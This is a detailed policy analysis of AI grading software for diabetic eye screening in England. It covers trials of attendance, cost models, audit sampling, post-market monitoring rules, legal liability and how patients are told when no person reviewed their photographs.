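Planted cases might also keep graders alert. Airports already add images of weapons to luggage X-rays and tell screeners immediately whether they caught them. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. They tested volunteers in a laboratory, and it is unclear how long the benefit would last in a year of grading. With EyeArt, making a separate audit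 batch 10% referable would require planting about 560 extra sets with disease a year. Mixing the queue would raise the referable share further without planting any.

The English programme's monthly online test is easier to run, but disease is common in it, so it would probably not detect a decline in attention. The radiologists in the breast screening study did far better in a session where disease was common than they did at work. A grader could likewise pass every test and still overlook many of the rare cases in an audit sample.

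## Before-and-after studies, trials, cost models and surveys

Researchers have measured some of the software's effects on patients, staff and budgets once a service starts using it. Accuracy tests cannot show these effects. The studies mainly measure how many people get screened and how many of those referred then see an eye doctor.

### Four before-and-after studies

The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 reviewers looked for studies that compared screening with and without software in countries similar to the UK. The four studies they relied on each compared a service before and after it introduced software.

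| Place | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Stanford clinics | IDx-DR replaced specialists who read photographs remotely, from April 2021 | Patients with a yearly eye examination rose from 67.2% to 78.1% in two years |
| Over 30 Johns Hopkins clinics | Some adopted IDx-DR in 2020 | The share examined rose 7.4 percentage points at those clinics and fell 0.3 at the others |
| Two rural practices in Maine | One adopted EyeArt in January 2021 | The odds that its patients were screened went from 0.86 to 2.82 times those at the other practice |
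| Navarre, Spain | Family doctors saw software's advice before grading, from July 2020 | The doctors referred 13% fewer patients, but the share called in for an eye examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65% |

The pandemic makes the Stanford and Navarre results hard to interpret, because neither study had a comparison group. Stanford's baseline period, from September 2019 to March 2021, included months when many people stayed away from clinics. Screening would probably have recovered somewhat without the software. The clinics also seem to have been working on other improvements at the same time.

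The Maine study had a comparison practice but did not adjust properly for differences between the patients. Its odds ratio of 2.82 also makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it compares odds rather than rates. The practice with software reached its target of screening 67% of patients. If that was its rate when the odds ratio was calculated, the other practice was screening about 42%, so patients at the practice with software were about 1.6 times as likely to be screened.

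The Johns Hopkins study provides the best evidence of the four. It compared about 5,500 patients a year at clinics that adopted the software with about 12,000 at clinics that did not, and adjusted for differences between the two groups. The gain was largest among Black patients, whose screening rate rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with software and fell by 0.6 at the others. At the clinics with software, the gap in screening rates between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. Clinics were not randomly assigned to use the software, so those that adopted it may also have been trying harder to get patients screened.

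England could not expect the same gains. In the American clinics, software allowed people to be tested during an ordinary visit to their doctor. The English programme already invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 and over, and most of them attend. Using software to grade the photographs afterwards does not give people a new reason to attend.

The Navarre study is closer to the English proposal, because people there still graded in stages. The reviewers think the doctors became better at choosing whom to refer, since referrals were about 1.7 times as likely as before to lead to an eye examination. That is plausible, though people who missed screening during the pandemic may also have had more disease when they came back. The figures cover only patients the doctors referred, so they cannot show whether the doctors and the software sent home more people with disease.

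### Why nobody has measured sight loss

None of the four studies measured sight loss, and a trial of the English proposal that did so would have to be very large. England certified 840 people as blind from diabetic eye disease in 2018/19, out of about 2.2 million screened a year. A trial would need about 1.1 million people in each of two groups, together the whole programme, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a fifth in that rate within a year. Five years of follow-up would reduce this to about 230,000 in each group. The software's misses would probably cause a much smaller rise, because most people would return for screening before they lost sight, and detecting a smaller rise would take even more people.

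The reviewers recognise this problem and suggest that comparing the accuracy of software and human graders might be a reasonable compromise. This compromise would be easier to accept if someone had compared the final grades from the two complete pathways. Proliferative disease occurs earlier and more often than blindness, so researchers could also count people who develop it soon after a clear result.

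### Trials of attendance

In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results of a randomised trial in Tanzania, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the group screened with software attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group screened in the usual way. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days with software and 36.9 days without. (LMICs are low- and middle-income countries.)

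*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) set out the design before the trial. Everyone had photographs taken in the same way. In one group, a program called SELENA+ graded them on the spot, and a member of staff immediately explained the result in person. In the other group, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs later, and patients heard the result by phone, typically after two to four weeks. Staff used the same script for both groups.

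The trial therefore tested the software together with a quick result and a conversation in person. The quick result may have mattered most, because many older and poorer people in the region have little access to a phone. In an earlier screening programme in the same area, only 42% of people referred with potentially sight-threatening disease reached the hospital.

Attendance could have doubled even if the software had missed a lot of disease. The main outcome was the share of people with true referable disease who reached the clinic, so anyone the software wrongly cleared would normally count as not attending. In an earlier test in Zambia, SELENA+ detected 92% of referable disease. If it did as well in Tanzania, about 39% of the people it flagged attended. At that rate, software that detected only half the disease would have brought 19.5% of people with referable disease to the clinic, still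 slightly more than the usual service. A result like this is good evidence that software can improve access to care, but it provides little evidence about whether the people it clears are safe.

The trial collected the information needed to count missed cases, because UK-certified graders were to read every participant's photographs without knowing the other grades, but the International Centre for Eye Health's summary covers only attendance. Cleland and colleagues warned in advance that the trial was too small to show an effect on treatment or sight.

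A smaller trial in Rwanda separated the effect of a quick result from the effect of the software. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), software identified 275 people who needed referral. Half got their result at once, and the other half got it three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs. Attendance was 51.5% among those told at once and 39.6% among those told later, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

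Leigh and colleagues combined six studies, including the Rwandan trial, and found that people referred after software screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.18 to 3.03, and they rate the evidence as low in certainty. Some of the studies compared very different groups. In an American trial with young people, 16 of the 25 whom software flagged saw an eye doctor, compared with 18 of the 83 who were only told to have their eyes examined. The flagged group had heard that they had signs of disease, which is a good reason to go whether software or a person found them.

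The combined results also suggest that one more person attends for about every four people referred in a software pathway. Leigh and colleagues mistakenly describe these four as people screened. If one in ten people screened needed a referral, about 40 people would have to be screened for each extra attendance.

People who get a quick result may still not go for follow-up care. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study from India, only nine of 64 people referred after software screening followed the advice, and five of those nine went to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

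England would see little of the gain in attendance under the current proposal. If the software flagged a patient's photographs, a secondary grader would still have to read them before the service could tell the patient, so people with disease would not get an immediate result. They might hear sooner if graders had a shorter queue.

### A trial that looked at the people software cleared

HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to testing safe clearance. It involved 276 people whose retinal photographs suggested swelling of the macula. The usual service referred everyone in one group. In the other group, software read optical coherence tomography scans, which show swelling directly, and the results helped determine who needed a referral.

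The published percentages imply that 83 of the 137 people in the software group avoided a referral. All 41 people with swelling were referred, though with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. Everyone in the trial had already been flagged from their photographs, whereas under the English proposal software would clear people at the first step.

Other screening programmes may not fill this gap soon. For example, a specialist still reads every scan in the NHS breast screening trial that began in November 2026.

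### What the cost models found

The main English cost study is still *An observational study to assess if automated diabetic retinopathy image assessment software* (Tufail, Kapetanakis and colleagues, 2016). It used a decision tree, which lists the routes a patient can take through screening and weights the cost of each by its probability. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting costs per patient in US dollars.

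| Arrangement | Cost per patient | Saving | Referable disease the software detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $39.25 | – | – |
| EyeArt replaces primary grader | $34.26 | 13% | 93.8% |
| EyeArt filters | $33.30 | 15% | 93.8% |
| Retmarker replaces primary grader | $31.00 | 21% | 85.0% |
| Retmarker filters | $32.48 | 17% | 85.0% |

The cheapest arrangement used the software that missed more disease. The model covered costs over 17 months, too short to include most of the treatment and sight loss that might follow a missed case. It measured success by whether people got the appropriate screening outcome, not by their health or sight.

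The savings estimate is also out of date, because the version of EyeArt in the study cleared only 20% of people without retinopathy, while v3.0.0 cleared 73.6% of them in the later London test. A newer version should save more human work, but it would save a service money only if the manufacturer's fee were low enough. Screening people every two years would reduce the saving.

A Scottish model, *Cost effectiveness of implementing automated grading* (2007), estimated that software would save the NHS £201,600 a year in grading and quality assurance. Human grading would find more referable disease, at a cost of £4,088 for each additional case. Dividing the saving by that figure suggests that software would miss about 49 more cases a year in Scotland than human graders would.

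Whether £4,088 is a reasonable price depends on what happens to those 49 people. Most would probably have maculopathy that did not yet need treatment. If 13.2% needed laser treatment, as in the Scottish maculopathy study mentioned earlier, human grading would cost about £31,000 for each extra person treated. Many of these people would have been found at their next visit anyway. The model's result, that software was probably better value, is reasonable on those figures, but the software and the treatments have changed since then.

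### Pricing missed cases

Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 cost models from around the world, including these two, and classed 13 as favourable to software. Many of the models rest on weak assumptions. They often take accuracy from tests on stored photographs and make too little allowance for photographs that the software cannot read. Most also leave out any improvement in attendance after a quick result, which could make software look worse value than it is.

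How a model treats missed cases can determine its result. A Norwegian model from 2024 assumed that both EyeArt and ophthalmologists were 100% accurate, so neither missed any cases and the software was bound to win if it was cheaper. A Shanghai model from 2023 assumed that experts found all disease and software found 80.5%. The software cost $9.60 per person compared with $10.10 for experts, a saving of only 50 cents, and was poor value in the model.

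Another Chinese model, from 2024, compared different thresholds and included the cost of blindness over 30 years. A sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 80.3% gave the best value. The most accurate software in the model had lower sensitivity (93.3%) and higher specificity (87.7%). If a tenth of the people screened had disease, the more sensitive setting would produce about 18 extra false alarms for each extra case found. This supports the view that an English service, where false alarms cost little, should accept many of them to avoid missing disease.

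*Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) presents the newest model, which compares software with examinations by eye-care professionals in American health systems. It cannot show whether replacing one grader in an English pathway would save money.

### What the audit sample would cost

Leigh and colleagues' list of what the 18 models included has no separate cost for checking a sample of the software's negatives. The earlier example of 100,000 people a year allows a rough estimate. With EyeArt, people would read 5,290 sampled sets and find about 22 missed cases. In the Scottish models, human grading cost $1.91 per patient. At that price, the sample would cost about $10,000 a year, or $460 for each missed case found. Wages have risen since then, but even at five times the price, each missed case would cost about $2,300 to find.

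Missed cases of proliferative disease are so rare in the sample that finding each one would cost more than $80,000 at the higher price. The sample is therefore worth paying for mainly to detect faults.

In the same example, replacing primary graders with EyeArt while people check a 10% sample would save about 88,000 human readings a year. Dropping the sample would increase that saving by only 6%, and doubling the sample to 20% would reduce it by the same amount. Having people read every AI-negative case would cut the saving by more than half.

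The software fee would matter much more. If each human reading cost $1.91, saving 88,000 readings would cover a fee of up to about $1.70 per patient. If each reading cost five times as much, the limit would be about $8.40. Some of the American models assume a fee of around $30, which would make the software more expensive than the human work it replaced. A national contract should be much cheaper per patient, but the NHS would also have to pay for installation, training and monitoring.

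Rudnicka and colleagues conclude from their London test that software could help manage rising demand cost-effectively. Their study measured accuracy, so cost-effectiveness remains to be shown. In *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, Rudnicka (2025) argues that software must be better value than the existing pathway and that services cannot adopt it if it adds cost without improving outcomes or reducing pressure on staff.

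### What patients and staff would accept

The 2026 reviewers did not assess acceptance, and they excluded interview studies from their search for wider effects. The committee's 2021 review listed studies on the social and ethical side of AI in screening generally, and concluded that this evidence needed further assessment.

A small group of patients and members of the public advised the 2026 reviewers. The group thought the most sensitive systems looked promising but worried about the shortage of UK data and the large differences between products. It wanted pilot studies in different parts of the country and clear information for patients about the software's benefits and limits. The views of such a small group cannot show how most people with diabetes would feel.

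The answers to any survey would depend heavily on its wording. People might readily agree that AI could "help" to grade their photographs, but that suggests software working alongside a person. To ask fairly, researchers would need to tell people that no person would look at most of the photographs the software cleared, and that their next photographs might not be taken for two years. They should also explain that only one person looks at most normal photographs today. Otherwise, people may compare the software with a more thorough service than they get.

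Trials can show whether people take part, but not whether they would accept the same arrangement as routine care. The trial in Tanzania, for example, included only people who agreed to be randomised. Cleland and colleagues did use patients' views to design the service. They held two focus groups to help write the script for explaining results, and 300 earlier interviews had shown that people were more likely to attend if they knew that retinopathy was treatable and where the hospital was.

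Staff may say they accept software and still ignore it. The doctors in Navarre differed widely in how many of the software's referrals they followed, so a survey of English graders would need to be compared with how the graders act when the software is in use. Rudnicka warns that a badly introduced tool could undermine staff confidence, and argues that software should free people for more complex work instead of replacing them.

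### The proposed in-service evaluation

The 2026 reviewers want an in-service evaluation to answer the questions that earlier studies left open. They would include only systems that are at least as sensitive as human graders, show no bias by age or ethnicity, and have the necessary approval.

The evaluation would measure:

- the accuracy of the software and of the whole pathway, by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity
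- how often the software fails to give a result
- how secondary graders respond to the photographs it flags
- workload, reporting times and staff training
- referrals for examination and for treatment
- costs, and whether patients and staff accept the change

Given the weaknesses of the before-and-after studies, a service evaluating the software could first run it silently, with primary graders working as usual and nobody acting on its results. Every set of photographs would then have both a software result and a human grade, without any added risk to patients. In the example of 100,000 people, EyeArt would flag nearly 18,000 of the roughly 67,000 sets that a primary grader called normal. If secondary graders also read those flagged sets, the service would learn how much disease its primary graders now miss, which the London test could not measure.

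A silent test could not show how graders behave when the software takes over part of their work. Researchers could learn this only if some centres started using the software while others continued as before. If they randomised the order in which centres switched, they could separate the software's effects from other changes happening at the same time.

Results for individual centres will be uncertain even if the study is well designed. If a centre had 100 cases of proliferative retinopathy in a year and the software flagged all of them, the software's true sensitivity there could still be as low as 97%. Several centres would have to pool their results to measure reliably how well the software detects severe disease in a particular age or ethnic group.

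Compatibility with existing record systems could also influence which product gets tested. Rudnicka writes that most English screening programmes use Optomize, a record system supplied by NEC, and that grading software must work smoothly with it. NEC's own grading software might be the easiest to connect, but it would save much less work than EyeArt.

The UK National Screening Committee has yet to update its recommendation, and no English site appears to have begun an in-service evaluation.

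## Rules on monitoring, and who answers for a missed case

In Great Britain, the manufacturer has the main legal duty to monitor medical software after selling it, while the screening service that uses the software remains responsible for its patients. The device rules do not specify how many missed cases in an audit sample should trigger action, or who must then switch the software off.

### An alarm at one screening centre

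Suppose a London-sized centre has replaced its primary graders with software as accurate as EyeArt, and the manufacturer installs a new version in January. In August a secondary grader finds new blood vessels in photographs from the audit sample, and an arbitration grader agrees. This is the third missed case of proliferative retinopathy (R3) since the update, and it triggers an alarm on the service's control chart.

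The three people whose cases were found in the sample go to hospital. Three cases in a random tenth suggest about 30 in all, whereas the centre would normally expect four in eight months. The true number could be from 7 to about 85. The people outside the sample have received letters saying their result was clear.

The alarm went off only because this service had chosen a trigger level. A human grader with a test sensitivity of 80% or less should come off unsupervised work, but the English programme has no equivalent limit for software. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, advises organisations in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to monitor AI for drift and have a procedure for escalating problems. It lets organisations set their own thresholds but recommends controls on changing them. Without such controls, a service short of graders could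 be tempted to raise its trigger level after a bad quarter.

Under national guidance on screening incidents, the service should report the rise in missed cases to its regional quality assurance team and the body that commissions it. The national programme can then check whether other centres using the new version have also found more missed cases. If they have, the update is the likely cause. If not, the centre's cameras are worth checking, although a rise at other centres may take months to show.

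It is unsettled who could suspend the software across England. The UK National Screening Committee only advises governments. Macdonald and colleagues suggest safety measures for a trial, such as a larger audit sample, but do not set a stopping rule or say who would apply it. A programme would need to settle both before any patient gets a result from the software alone.

### What the manufacturer and the regulator must do

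The current British rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect on 16 June 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains them in *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025). Every manufacturer must have a written plan for collecting and analysing information about its device in use. The rules do not cover devices that a health service makes for itself, so software built inside the NHS would need separate arrangements.

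A false negative counts as an incident if it supports a clinical decision, such as sending someone back to routine screening. It is a serious incident if it caused serious harm, or could have in other circumstances. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* adds that delayed diagnosis is a form of harm, and that an incident is serious if it could lead to serious harm if it happened again. The three missed cases of R3 are therefore reportable even though the audit caught them. A missed case of mild maculopathy is harder to classify.

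The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. It has ten days if someone died or suffered serious harm of a kind its risk analysis had not foreseen, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. A faulty update released across England might well count as such a threat. But each period starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so the deadlines do not limit how long a screening service can take to pass on what its graders have found.

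NHS staff can also report directly to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Many clinicians do not know the scheme covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of responses to a national call for evidence.

Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in false negatives compared with the performance stated in the product's instructions. They choose the threshold and the statistical method, and must be able to justify the method to the MHRA. If the instructions stated a sensitivity of 95% for referable disease, software that had achieved 98.2% could fall to 95% and still perform as stated. In the example of 100,000 people a year, missed cases would rise from 225 to 625. A screening service therefore needs its own trigger, based on how the software has performed with its patients.

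The manufacturer must investigate and, if people are at risk of serious harm, take corrective action, such as withdrawing the software, correcting it or advising services on how to follow up patients. It must send the MHRA a draft of its safety notice, but can warn customers at once if the matter is urgent. It must normally answer the MHRA's questions within three working days, but there is no legal deadline for finishing the investigation.

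The MHRA can already order a company to stop supplying a device while it investigates a safety concern. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, wants the MHRA to have stronger powers. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission's September report proposes that new AI models start under close supervision and that all AI devices be monitored continuously. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists further proposals, including regular performance reports, fines, and contracts that divide the safety work between manufacturer and health service.

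These are recommendations, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare says a government response will follow separately. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, also co-wrote Macdonald's guidance. The proposal to divide the work in contracts may be the most useful one for eye screening, because the manufacturer knows what changed in its software but cannot see which cleared patients had disease unless the service shares its graders' findings.

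### Switching the software off

Besides carrying on as before or returning to fully human grading, the centre could keep the software running while people read every set it clears. The table gives the extra work for the London-sized centre, assuming each grader makes 3,500 readings a year, as now.

| Response | Extra readings a week | Extra graders |
|---|---|---|
| Double the audit sample to 20% | about 100 | 1 or 2 |
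| Read every set the software clears | about 920 | 14 |
| Switch the software off | about 1,700 | 25 |

If graders read every set of photographs the AI cleared, they would protect new patients from the fault, and this would take little more than half the work of switching the AI off. But a centre that had cut its staff to match the reduced workload would have only about 15 graders, so even this would nearly double their workload. Neighbouring centres could help if the fault were local, but if a national update had caused it, they would all need extra graders in the same week.

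Going back to the previous version may be the quickest remedy, if the manufacturer still supports it and the contract allows the service to use it. Otherwise the service could delay results or postpone appointments, which would also put people with disease at risk. The device rules do not require a health service to keep spare graders.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about suspension. Most medical AI that needs outside certification counts as high-risk under the Act, and an organisation using a high-risk system must monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. It must also appoint competent people to oversee the system and give them the power to override or stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to check each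 result, so a sampling arrangement could comply.

These duties will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. They would cover Portugal's screening programmes but not England's.

### The people already cleared

By August the new version would have cleared about 35,000 people at the centre, and nobody would have looked at the photographs of nearly 32,000 of them. Fifteen graders would need about seven months to read those photographs if they did nothing else.

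If the previous version is still available, the service could run it on the same photographs in about 90 hours, at ten seconds a set. Graders could start with the sets the old version flags and the new one cleared. This would find people affected by the update, but not those both versions miss. Calling everyone back for new photographs would take far longer and would make sense only if the old ones were inadequate.

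The manufacturer can advise on follow-up, but only the screening service can contact the patients. The device rules do not specify how far back the service must look. English health providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about unintended incidents that have caused significant harm or could do so. This duty clearly covers someone whose missed R3 has been found, but it is less clear whether the service must write to 32,000 people, nearly all of whom are well, before it knows whom the software missed. Re-reading the photographs promptly would avoid most of that problem.

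### When a new version replaces the old one

Evidence about one version of the software may not apply to the next. The favourable judgement in 2021, the London test and the main English cost study each covered a different version of EyeArt. Macdonald and colleagues want future cost models to allow for changes in accuracy between versions. An update could also improve average accuracy while making the software worse at detecting one sign of disease or less accurate in one group of patients.

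In Britain, the manufacturer has to show that the changed product is still safe and performs as intended. For devices that need outside certification, it must also tell the certifying body about substantial changes. NHS organisations assess the risks of a change under DCB0160, their own safety standard for introducing health software. None of these rules specifically requires the manufacturer or the service to repeat the test on English screening photographs, or the committee to reconsider its advice. The programme could itself refuse each new version until it has passed a test on a secret set of photographs.

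Under a law passed in 2022, manufacturers in the United States can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The agency's guidance asks them to describe the planned changes, set out how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method in the plan. Other significant changes still need a new application.

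For retinal software, such a plan might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera if sensitivity stayed above a stated minimum. The manufacturer retests the software, and the clinic need not repeat the tests. Patients get improvements sooner, but the safety of this approach depends heavily on the test set. A set with 57 cases of disease, like the one in the first AEYE-DS trial, could easily be too small to reveal a fall in sensitivity for R3. The British commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance.

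### Decisions that no person makes

UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions about people that computers make alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

Even with an audit sample, no person would take part in decisions to clear photographs outside it. Whether such a decision is "significant" is open to argument. A correct clear result changes little for most people, but a wrong one can delay treatment until sight is lost, so a cautious programme would assume that the rules apply.

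The 2025 Act relaxed the rules for most automated decisions but kept the restriction on those that use sensitive information, as Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* explains. Health information is in this category, so the programme would need either each patient's explicit consent or a basis in law together with a substantial public interest. If it relied on consent, people would still have to check the photographs of anyone who refused. A legal basis would be simpler to run, but the programme would have to identify one that clearly allowed software to clear patients without human review.

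Patients would also have the right to contest the decision and have a person step in. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in London's public services, stresses that human review must be competent, timely and more than a token gesture. In eye screening, this would presumably mean that a trained grader reads the photographs without simply accepting the software's result. If 1% of the people the software cleared asked for this, the London-sized centre would have about 500 extra sets to read a year, a manageable number that is about a tenth of the audit sample.

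The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, put out draft guidance for consultation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Who is liable

English courts have not settled how negligence law applies when medical software misses a disease. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, published a non-binding view in July 2026, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises. In its view, software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, and a hospital cannot be liable for it in the way an employer is for a careless employee. But a hospital has a duty to treat patients safely that it cannot pass to anyone else. The taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable for harm caused by AI even if it had not been negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable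 for not using AI* (2026) quotes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust, which could not escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect.

Clyde & Co, another law firm, accepts in its *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that the trust has this duty. But it expects defendants to argue that there was no negligence if a clinician reasonably relied on software that turned out to be wrong. This argument matters in screening because every screening test misses some disease, so a missed case does not by itself prove a lack of care.

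A court could ask whether a competent grader would have cleared the same photographs. The precedent is *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), in which women had developed cervical cancer after screeners passed their smears as normal. The Court of Appeal upheld their claims because a competent screener could not have been confident that the smears were normal. On that approach, a service would probably be liable if software cleared an eye with obvious new vessels, but might not be if the only sign was a faint haemorrhage. Experts could judge this from the stored photographs, without knowing how the software had reached its result.

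The patient would also have to show that earlier detection would probably have prevented the harm. This would be easier for someone with untreated R3 than for someone whose mild maculopathy was caught a year later. A service that had ignored an alarm would be in a much weaker position than one that had followed a national protocol.

NHS Resolution expects most claims to be against the NHS organisation rather than the developer. Its schemes cover negligence in NHS care that involves AI, including pilot projects, so they would cover an in-service evaluation. In its guidance, however, it tells clinicians to check an AI result before any clinical decision, and to treat AI as support for their judgement unless someone has explicitly authorised otherwise. Nobody would check most negative results under the English proposal, so the programme would need to authorise this explicitly.

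The NHS might struggle to recover its costs from the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Clyde & Co doubt that it covers software supplied separately from equipment. The Act might therefore cover grading software built into a camera but not the same software on a remote server. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. NHS Resolution adds that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, a particular problem because diabetic eye disease can take years to damage sight. It advises NHS bodies to require manufacturers to hold enough insurance, and to agree in the contract how the NHS would recover the cost of a claim.

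In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, because they are best placed to manage the risk. This argument is strong when a clinic buys a finished diagnosis from a company, but weaker in the English proposal, where the screening service would choose the threshold and the size of the audit sample, and decide what to do after an alarm.

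People disagree about whether existing law is good enough. The taskforce thinks English law is flexible enough to deal with AI. Browne Jacobson reports that in the national call for evidence, which had 761 responses, between 77% and 88% of each group thought the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Those who chose to respond may have been unusually worried. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* argues that negligence law can assign blame sensibly in a particular case, but that nobody can predict the result until courts have decided some cases. Predictability matters to a screening programme because it has to agree its contracts before anyone is harmed.

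### Telling patients that no person looked

The national commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found that patients want to know when AI is involved in their care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, argues in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients need clear information about how AI is used and easy ways to raise concerns, because this builds confidence.

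There are also practical reasons to tell people that only software has read their photographs. They can then ask for a human reading, and they can exercise their right to contest the decision only if they know about it. If their sight gets worse, they may be less inclined to assume that an expert has already ruled out a problem, although a clear result from a person should not stop anyone seeking help either.

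The case against a prominent notice is that it could worry patients about a result that may be at least as reliable as a human grader's. Some might lose trust and stop attending screening, which would probably do more harm than the software's few misses of severe disease. Patients are not currently told when a single grader has cleared them, so telling them about the software could seem inconsistent. The commission recommends a "proportionate" approach to informing patients, which would allow a general leaflet instead of a statement in each result letter.

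A leaflet alone would probably not be enough. In workshops for the commission, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and called human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Many people would take "human oversight" to mean that somebody had looked at their own photographs. Calling a 10% audit "human oversight" would mislead them, much as Scotland's assurance that trained staff have reviewed the results does now.

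The result letter could say that software found no diabetic eye disease, that no member of staff has looked at the photographs, and how to ask for someone to check them. People in the audit sample would need a different letter, because a grader would have looked at their photographs.
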